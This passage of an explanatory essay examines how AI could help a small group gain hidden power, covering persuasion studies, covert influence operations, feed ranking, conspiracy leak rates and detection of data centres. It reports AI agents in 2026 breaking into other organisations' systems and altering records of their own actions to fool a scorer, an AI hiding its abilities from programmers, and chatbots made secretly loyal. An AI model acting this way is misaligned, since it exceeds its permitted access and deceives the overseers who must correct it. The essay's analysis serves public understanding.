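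AI agents don't remove every obstacle to hiding an identity. An AI system can't legally own a company or open an ordinary bank account in its own name, so a person or company still has to be the account holder. A crypto wallet doesn't require one. The company that runs the AI model may also keep logs of what the agent did, which gives investigators a new source of evidence, unless the owner runs an open-weight model on private computers. Investigators can also use AI, which is well suited to comparing millions of transactions for shared patterns.

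Several proposals would tie AI agents to the people or organisations they act for. Alan Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, which could be used to find information about the system and who is responsible for it. Tobin South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a user sign a digital credential stating what an agent may do in the user's name, so that a website could check both the agent and its authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping, with signed records of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

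Agent identifiers work best for people who want others to trust their agents. Someone who wants to hide will send an agent without one, so identifiers only help if banks, shops and websites turn such agents away. That would also shut out people with good reasons for privacy, such as a journalist investigating a violent government.

*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, tries to avoid this conflict with a credential that would prove its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer would give each person only one. A betting site that allowed one account per credential could have stopped Théo from opening eleven accounts without learning his name. But people could still act as nominees by selling or lending their credentials to others.

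Even if an agent can be traced with certainty to its principal, the principal may be a company. If that company was formed in a place that doesn't record the owners of companies formed there, as is now true of the United States, a bank could verify that the agent acts for a certain Delaware firm and still not know who owns the firm.

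## How opinion can be influenced without the source being recognised

An owner who can run many accounts without anyone connecting them can also use them to spread opinions. Théo split his bets so that one large buyer would look like several small ones, and someone can make one person's opinion look like that of many people in the same way. But fake accounts are only one way to influence people who don't recognise the source, and on the evidence so far they are probably not the most effective.

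### What the audience fails to notice

Suppose a company wants a town to approve a large data centre, and the residents are arguing about it online. The company could open 200 accounts in the names of invented residents who all support the plan. People reading the posts wouldn't know that they all had one author.

If the company owned the app where the argument takes place, it could move the supportive posts to the top without changing or removing any. Real people would have written every post sincerely, and residents would not notice the posts they never scrolled far enough to see.

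If the company made the chatbot that residents ask about noise and electricity prices, it could train the chatbot to emphasise jobs and say little about noise. Residents would know they were talking to an AI and could probably name its maker, but they would miss the slant because they would have no neutral answer for comparison.

People who run fake accounts exploit the fact that agreement among independent people is evidence. Suppose each resident of a town judges correctly 60% of the time whether a building plan is good. One resident's approval should then multiply a reader's odds that the plan is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Approval from ten independent residents should multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Ten accounts run by one person should count only once, so a reader who takes them for ten people overrates the evidence almost fortyfold. Most people give some weight to what their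 neighbours seem to think, even though they don't calculate it this way.

### How much one conversation can change

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The chat typically took 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

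Compared with the control group, the AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They then reached 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance.

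In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A chat with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years increased the average by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims also changed minds more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could barely tell when the other side was making things up.

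An AI posing as a person in a live chat would lose this advantage, because it would have to write slowly to avoid giving itself away. Even when slowed, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and one operator could run thousands of copies.

The effects mostly faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months.

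### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Unlike these participants, the users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, did not know they were taking part in research. Users post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and mark any comment that changes their mind. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, recounts that a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies, which researchers had first reviewed, between November 2024 and March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments.

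iAfrica describes a draft of the results, in which the AI comments were three to six times as successful as human ones at earning these marks. The researchers also wrote that no user had ever raised the concern that an AI might be behind the comments.

The experiment had serious ethical faults. The researchers did not ask the users for consent, and they falsely told the AI models that the users had given it. The models posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum's moderators learned of the test only after it ended. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes the researchers apologising for breaking the forum's rules but arguing that the topic was important enough to justify it. The university stood by its approval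 of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team then decided not to publish, so the figures never went through peer review.

The comparison with humans is also weak because the human average presumably includes every hasty one-sentence comment. A fair test would assign posts at random to a human or an AI. The experiment is better evidence that AI comments can pass as human on a busy forum for four months, although some users may have been suspicious without saying so.

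### From a conversation to an electorate

People who post on r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour. Most voters have not asked for an argument and are not paid to sit through one. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of ten million voters to chat for 14 minutes with an AI as persuasive as those in the experiments. Average opinion in the electorate would then move by 1% of 13 points, or 0.13 points, and only about 0.02 points would remain ten months later.

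At £12 an hour, paying participants for those 100,000 conversations would cost about £280,000. A billionaire could easily afford that, though paying voters to chat would be hard to keep secret. A bigger obstacle than money is that people who would never volunteer for such a chat may also be harder to persuade. Rival campaigns can also use the same AI, which would cancel out some of the effects. A campaign that reached only undecided voters in a very close race could still change the result.

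The best-known covert campaign on social media seems to have reached few people. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. A study published in 2023 linked survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results: 1% of users saw 70% of the Russian content, and the study detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The posts weren't assigned at random, so the researchers could have missed a small effect, and the study doesn't cover Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails. The results are still a good reason not to infer influence from the number of posts.

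### Swarms of AI accounts

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on operations like the Russian one, where employees had to write every post. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm might first map who talks to whom, then place a few personas in each community, test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. After months of ordinary conversation, the personas would look like regular members.

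The main danger described in the paper is a false consensus. Platforms usually find fake accounts because they behave too similarly, for instance by posting the same text in the same minute, and a swarm could avoid detection by giving each persona its own slang and schedule. Platforms could still search for unlikely patterns of coordination, as the paper proposes, but real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Platforms also have a reason not to search too thoroughly, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures they show to advertisers.

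Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and much of their paper is about what swarms *could* do. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses the danger in Africa, distinguishes true swarms from networks of invented personas that people still largely direct. Most operations that AI companies have exposed so far are networks of this second kind.

### The operations that AI companies found

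Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude models. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, where content stays in a single community on a single platform, to Category Six, where it leads to consequences such as violence or a change of policy. The table lists five of these operations, followed by two that OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

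| Operation | What the operators produced or ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts that imitated spontaneous comments | 1 |
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | 2 |
| Turkish technology company, aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation | 3 |
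| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a local FM radio station | 4 |
| Chinese campaign on US tariffs and technology | Short comments and cartoons on X | 1 |
| Fake research institute promoted from Russia | A website with many copied articles, and Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | 3 (lower end) |

The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible reaction. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic got the highest rating because it had a real radio station. OpenAI similarly concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that the popularity of the accounts posting the material seemed to matter more than the use of AI. AI has made content very cheap to produce, but operators still struggle to find an audience.

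Two of the operations in the table sold influence to clients. Anthropic traced the fake news sites to the agency but couldn't confirm who paid for them. A rich client can therefore stay hidden even after investigators find the accounts, websites and contractor.

These reports leave out every operation that nobody discovered. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to write, but not what happens to the material after it leaves the company's service. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators sometimes use several AI models at different stages, so each developer may see only part of an operation. Neither company can see an operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers, and OpenAI reports that China's covert online campaigns emphasise such models. The discovered operations may be unusually clumsy, and in some cases the companies stopped them before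 they could build an audience. Their low ratings are good evidence that fake accounts often fail, but they show little about what the most careful operators achieve.

### Ranking what people see

The owner of a social media platform already has the audience that these operators lack. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 active American users of X for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each user to the algorithmic feed, where X selects and orders the posts, or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows.

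About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed before the experiment, and those who moved to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative. About 25% of them thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. Their party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change measurably.

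Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no measurable effect on their politics. The researchers think this is because users had followed conservative activists they found through the algorithmic feed, and kept seeing their posts after the switch. Posts from news organisations made up 11% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% of the chronological one.

This may explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Most of these people had already used ranked feeds for years, so the experiment could not rule out an earlier effect of the ranking.

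Gauthier and colleagues can't be sure of this explanation. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who don't, and only about 1,200 participants had chosen one. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

The experiment also doesn't show that Elon Musk, who had bought the platform the year before, ordered the slant. An earlier study found that the platform's ranking already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners. A formula that promotes whatever gets the most reactions could have this effect without anyone intending it. Deliberate ranking is certainly possible, though. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how those people felt about the opposing party. Users can't tell from their feed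 whether its slant is intended.

### AI advisers

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and unlike the targets of a fake account, they come to ask for advice. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had access to the same persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could still gain power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap AI could also help small charities compete with richer rivals.

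There is less direct evidence about biased advisers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people were about twice as likely to write a post that agreed with the assistant, and a survey found that their own opinions had shifted in the same direction. Most didn't notice that the assistant was biased. However, few people have firm views on this question, and the researchers measured opinions right after the task.

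A slant can also arise without anyone ordering it. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with chatbots that had no instructions to persuade them. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Outsiders may also be able to slant a chatbot's answers. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Russian network that copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people read, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train their models on it. A biased answer therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot's maker intended the bias.

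In February 2025, users who asked Musk's chatbot Grok to reveal its instructions found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company, xAI, blamed an employee and removed it. If a company instead trained a preference into a model, or secretly made the model loyal to one person, there would be no such instruction to find. The 80,000 Hours scenario about Apex AI depends on a hidden slant of this kind.

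Competition gives some protection, since people can ask a rival's chatbot the same question. But they need a reason to check, and most people who ask for help with a letter or a tax form don't consult a second chatbot.

### Disclosure rules

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to explain the main criteria behind their rankings and to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, that feed does little for someone who already follows accounts the algorithm recommended. The act also gives researchers the right to access platform data, which would make a slanted ranking easier to detect. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

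The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act began to apply in August 2026. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious, and companies whose systems generate text or images must mark the output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market got extra time to comply with the marking rule. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must say so, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception makes sense for newspapers, but an influence operation with its own editors could try to claim it too.

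China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The United States has no comparable federal law, though since 2019 California has banned bots that pose as humans to sell things or influence votes.

An operator who invents a thousand people is unlikely to label the posts honestly, so labelling rules depend on someone finding the operation. Labels may also be less effective than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that an AI wrote a message did not make it less persuasive. People who ask a chatbot a question already know that an AI wrote the reply, and a label doesn't show them which side the answer favours.

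A rule against slanted chatbot answers would need someone to decide what counts as neutral. A US executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only AI models that are "ideologically neutral", which gives the government of the day some influence over how those models answer. Independent testing avoids part of this problem, because researchers can put the same thousands of questions to several chatbots and publish the differences without deciding which answer is neutral. This works well for a slant that every user gets, but it could miss one that appears only in answers to certain people.

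## Whether a large operation could stay unnoticed

If a chatbot slants its answers for only a few people, no one else sees the slanted answers. An operation that aims to control most of the world is harder to hide, because it deals with millions of customers, workers and officials, any of whom might notice something odd. It can still succeed if they don't notice its effects, if they notice but can't tell who is responsible, or if they find out too late to act.

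Any one of these failures is enough to keep an operation from being stopped in time. Credit Suisse knew that Archegos was behind its risky positions and still didn't act soon enough. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, cites the philosopher David Coady's related point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their aim, so one exposed later has not necessarily failed.

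### The Omega Team, stage by stage

Amazon Mechanical Turk is probably too small for the Omegas' first business. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis estimated in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018) that a little over 2,000 people were working on the site at any moment. Hara and colleagues found that year that the typical worker earned about $2 an hour. At those rates, all the workers together earn roughly $100,000 a day, a tenth of the $1 million a day that the Omegas take.

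The team's accounts would also look strange. If the team splits $1 million a day among 5,000 accounts, each earns $200, while a person working eight hours at $2 an hour earns $16. The team would need over 60,000 accounts to look ordinary, and in the story it has "thousands". Amazon pays these accounts and also rents out the computers that do the work, so it could compare the payments with the computer use. It also asks American workers for a tax number, which invented people don't have. Human workers would notice that their tasks had disappeared. But Amazon would probably conclude that it had found ordinary fraud, and close the accounts. The team would lose some income but keep Prometheus. It would then have to ask the company's finance chief for money, which is merely awkward in the version of the story that Nautilus published.

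The media company could not escape notice. At 49 cents an episode, $100 million a day means about 200 million paid episodes a day, and banks, card companies and tax offices would all see the payments. But the payments would look like those of a very successful legal business. The weak point is the claim that small studios make the films. Rival studios would try to hire the animators and find that they didn't exist. Tax inspectors would want proof that the studios had done the work, because payments to suppliers reduce taxable profit. A local reporter could also visit a fake supplier in an afternoon. The Omegas place these suppliers in cities where they expect few curious journalists to go, but one of them, Tiruchchirappalli in India, has about a million people.

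When people in the story suspect a strong AI, the team hires spokespeople in Manhattan and real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus. Today the team could admit that it animates its series with AI, as many companies do, and hide only how capable the AI is.

The inventions attract the attention of people who are harder to fool. In the tale, each group of scientists believes that colleagues at another site wrote the research reports, but a physicist who reads about a new physical effect usually wants to talk to whoever discovered it. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, with the inventors' names, and competitors read them. The lawyers who arrange the ownership of all these firms must know at least part of the secret. Investors in the tale notice that their trading programs have stopped working and that someone keeps outsmarting them, but they don't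 know who.

Free news channels without advertisements would make people ask who was paying for them, and many countries require broadcasters to tell a regulator who owns them. Even in the story, people eventually discover that the Omegas own the consortia that bought rival networks' channels, but little happens because most voters by then like what they are getting. In reality, somebody would very likely notice something at every stage, and a journalist or tax office would have a good chance of linking the larger firms to each other within a year or two. It is less clear that a government would act, because owning many popular companies isn't a crime.

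### Whether states would find the leading project

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that a government would nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to an intelligence explosion, and that powerful states would go after foreign projects through espionage, theft or even force. The Omegas' chief executive likewise warns them that governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code.

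A government can only do this if it detects the project in time. Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard, presumably because few people thought such a machine was near, and that they would start looking once respected scientists changed their minds. He thought agencies could track the leading project by watching the few best-funded groups, but that stopping all such work would be much harder because AI research then needed little more than a personal computer. The most capable models now need data centres that cost billions of dollars, which makes the leaders easier to watch than he assumed.

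In Bostrom's "covert preparation" phase, described elsewhere in the book, the AI itself hides its abilities from its programmers until it is strong enough to act openly. The same reasoning applies to a human team, which needs to hide only until nobody can stop it. How long that takes depends on how fast AI improves. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours or days, Bostrom thought the contest could be over before anyone noticed anything unusual. If it took years, rivals would have time to copy or steal the technology. Prometheus improves very quickly, but the Omegas still need years to sell films, build factories and win elections, so they must keep their secret for most of that time.

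### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He counted only leaks by insiders, whether deliberate or accidental, and assumed that one leak is enough to expose everything. If *N* people know the secret and each has a probability *p* of giving it away in a year, the yearly rate of exposure φ and the probability *L* that the secret is out after *t* years are

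φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

L(t) = 1 − exp(−tφ)

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals. In the first, Edward Snowden revealed the mass surveillance programme PRISM about six years after the US National Security Agency began it, and Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after learning that penicillin would cure them. He counted 6,700 insiders in that case. The third was misleading forensic evidence at the FBI, which involved 500 people and came out after six years. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for *p*. The first two cases give about 4 leaks per million people a year, and the FBI case gives 245. He used the lowest value, which makes a conspiracy most likely to stay secret.

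The second column of this table shows the chance of exposure within ten years at 4 leaks per million people a year. The third shows the chance at 400 per million, which is roughly the rate the PRISM case would imply if only 300 people had known about the programme.

| People who know | 4 leaks per million a year | 400 leaks per million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 96% |
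| 100,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. When the number of insiders, *N*, changed over time, for example because some died, Grimes multiplied the current rate, φ, by the time elapsed, *t*. Some of his curves for the probability of exposure therefore rose and then fell, although an exposed secret stays exposed. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) criticised this, as did readers on the journal's website, one of them less than a week after publication (PLOS ONE, *Reader Comments*, 2016). In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the product *tφ* with the integral of φ over time, so the curves can only rise. The two expressions are equal when *N* is constant, so the figures in the table are unaffected.

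The correction left another odd feature of the formula in place. Since φ can't exceed 1, even a secret that everyone on Earth knew would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

### How weak the data are

Grimes had only three cases, and the errors in them bias his estimate of *p* in opposite directions. He could only use secrets that had come out, so he may have overestimated how often people leak. But he also counted whole institutions as insiders, which makes each insider look more discreet than they were. Robbins points out that Grimes's PRISM figure includes the agency's janitors, when the real number of insiders might have been in the hundreds or tens. The right value of *p* could therefore easily be a hundred times higher than the one Grimes used, and for some groups it could be lower.

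Hagen also rejects the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Years before Snowden, an AT&T technician named Mark Klein said that his company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and two of the agency's employees raised similar concerns. Not much happened until Snowden produced documents. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a health service employee sent an editorial about the study to two major newspapers, which did nothing with it. A leak has an effect only if it is believable and somebody cares about it. So the formula can show how the risk grows with the number of insiders, but it can't give a reliable probability for any real secret.

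That relationship is why replacing staff with AI matters. If an operation used to need 1,000 people who understood it, and AI agents let 20 people run it, the chance of exposure within ten years falls from 4% to 0.08% at the lower leak rate, and from 96% to 8% at the higher one. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* also explains the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which is that people are more likely to betray a conspiracy if they would lose little and gain a lot by doing so. Twenty people who each expect a large share of the world's wealth also have much less to gain from talking than a thousand clerks on ordinary salaries.

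But *p* might change when the staff are machines. AI agents often record their reasoning and actions. One person with access to those files could copy them, as Snowden copied documents, and have a record of the whole operation in an afternoon. Employees replaced by the agents would also still remember what they had worked on.

### Delays in the incidents of 2026

Several AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests and research in 2026. These were accidents, and nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. But the dates show how long it can take people to notice what an AI system has done, find out whose it is and tell the public.

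| Incident | Action | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Main attack 8–13 July, after related activity from May | Hugging Face shortly before 16 July; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI by 12 August; the Australian agency on 11 September | 24 September |
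| Anthropic test breaches | From April | By late July | 30 July |
| Google test breaches | May | By late July | 18 September |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days but could not tell who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents without naming an owner. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly two days later (OpenAI, 2026). About 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

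In the Australian case, Services Australia did not notice when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on the portal the agency runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). The agency confirmed the weakness five days after the email and rated the incident "low" in impact. Four days later, the responsible minister's team told the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach.

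The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. In Tegmark's story, the media company takes about as long to reach $100 million a day after its launch.

How soon the public learned of the Anthropic and Google breaches depended largely on what each company decided to do. The breaches happened in tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular, which told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anthropic announced its cases within days (Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google confirmed its own on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google said it had made sure the three affected organisations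 knew. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended.

A plotter would probably have stayed hidden for longer than these companies did, because it would not have emailed Services Australia and would have tried to cover its tracks. The agents at Hugging Face did alter records of their own actions, but they were trying to fool an automated scoring system. But most of these breaches were small and brief, and people would have many more chances to discover an operation that had to continue for years. The table also omits undiscovered incidents, so the typical delay could be longer than it appears here.

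### Visible buildings and invisible use

Large data centres are much harder to hide than a break-in. One that draws 300 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 250,000 American homes, and nearly all of it leaves the site as heat. The owner needs a grid connection or its own power plant, along with permits, builders and about 200,000 advanced chips, so the power company, the local council and the chip supplier would know about it. The Omegas run their centres largely on solar power. To supply 300 megawatts around the clock, they would need about 25 square kilometres of panels, plus batteries.

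Outsiders already watch large data centres. Epoch AI estimates the power use of the largest ones from satellite images and permits, partly by counting their cooling equipment. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air with a thermal camera. The images showed more than 30 gas turbines running, although the company had applied for permits for only 15.

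An owner could rent thirty 10-megawatt sites instead. These would attract less attention, but the owner would deal with more landlords, and training one model across distant sites is harder.

A photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing. A company could move a tenth of its chips from serving customers to running its own unreleased models, and the building would look the same and use about as much power. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that a company could use its best models to automate its own AI research and gain a very large lead while outsiders saw only the older models on sale. Most scrutiny of a model begins at its release, so a model that is never released can avoid much of it. Stix and her colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance who may use such models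 and for what, and give governments some information about this use.

The incidents of 2026 support the concern that a large operation could stay unnoticed. OpenAI explained that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The agent in the Medicare case was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards. Outsiders learned what these systems were doing because the systems had broken into someone else's computers. If they had spent the same weeks designing better chips or planning a political campaign, there would have been no victim to report them.

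Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to send a state office confidential summaries, which they write themselves, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. This may help more, because hundreds of people at a company are likely to know that an unreleased model exists, though far fewer need to know what the chief executive asks it to do.

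## Absolute power before AI and what limited it

An employee who knows about a plan can reveal it, and one who is supposed to carry it out can refuse. Refusal was a problem for rulers long before computers existed, even for those who had nothing to hide. Several writers have concluded from this that no one can rule without other people's cooperation.

### Why the many obey the few

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in the early 1550s, Étienne de la Boétie asked why whole nations obey one man who has only the power they give him. He thought a chain of people who profit from the tyrant's rule keeps him in power, rather than his guards, since he believed that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by them. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, and they put six thousand more in charge of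 provinces and money. By the end of the chain, perhaps millions of people have something to lose if the tyrant falls.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the chain explains how one person can command a country in which he has met almost nobody. It also shows that he is vulnerable to the people closest to him, who know how suddenly he can turn on them. De la Boétie thought this was why favourites had killed so many tyrants. Everyone else could bring him down just by refusing to obey, though anyone who refuses alone will probably be punished by neighbours who still obey.

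David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that rulers depend on opinion because the governed always have more force. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by persuading them. One man can't physically hurt many people, so those who fear a tyrant fear what others will do on his orders. A ruler whom everybody hates can therefore stay in power as long as each person expects the rest to obey.

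Hume also doubted that wealth automatically brings power. He thought a class could own much of a country for centuries without governing it, because people are attached to their old constitution and would not support a seizure of power. But if the constitution gave the rich even a small share of power, they could easily enlarge it until it matched their property. His example was the House of Commons.

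### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists, presents a formal theory of whom a ruler must satisfy. Its main ideas had appeared in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler and some chance of becoming one of the supporters the ruler depends on. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, so the selectorate was large, but the winning coalition consisted of his relatives and the Republican Guard.

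Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year, and spending all of it on roads would be worth $50 to each citizen. If he depends on 100 generals and officials, he can give each of them $1 million instead, which they will prefer. If he depends on 5 million voters, he can give each of them only $20, so they will prefer the roads. With 2 million supporters, each would get $50 either way. A ruler with a small coalition therefore buys loyalty with private rewards, such as cash, monopolies and permission to take bribes, and can let the roads decay.

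The larger the selectorate, the less the ruler has to pay his supporters. Suppose a rival promises to divide the whole $100 million among 100 supporters chosen from a selectorate of 10,000. Someone who deserts the current ruler has a 1% chance of receiving $1 million, which is worth $10,000 on average. The ruler can keep his 100 supporters by paying each a little more than that, about $1 million in total, which leaves him about $99 million. If the selectorate were only 200 people, a deserter's chance would be 50%, and the ruler would have to pay about $50 million to keep his supporters.

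This is a simplification, because a real rival would offer more to the first people who joined him. But it shows why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rulers to want a small coalition and a large selectorate. They point out that almost any Soviet citizen had some chance of rising to political prominence, so leaders could easily replace anyone disloyal.

The theory also offers a reason why bad rulers last. According to Holcombe's review of *The Logic of Political Survival*, autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders, although democracies seem to give their citizens more peace and prosperity. Autocrats are in more danger than democratic leaders during their first year or two, while supporters are still unsure whether the new ruler can pay them.

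The theory's main weakness is measurement. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, which assesses how well the theory works for autocracies, questions whether its two central concepts are useful in countries without formal rules for how one leader replaces another. If nobody can say in advance who belongs to the coalition, it is easy to explain any coup afterwards as the ruler's failure to satisfy it. The political scientist Jessica Weeks also objects that members of a small coalition often have power of their own, through seniority or skill, and don't lose everything when the ruler falls. The theory is therefore more useful for understanding what rulers and supporters want than for predicting when a particular ruler will fall.

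### Why a minority can win a coup

Members of a coalition also have to guess what the other members will do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this problem using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each player mainly wants to make the same choice as the others. Soldiers don't want to fight their own army, and they especially don't want to be on the losing side.

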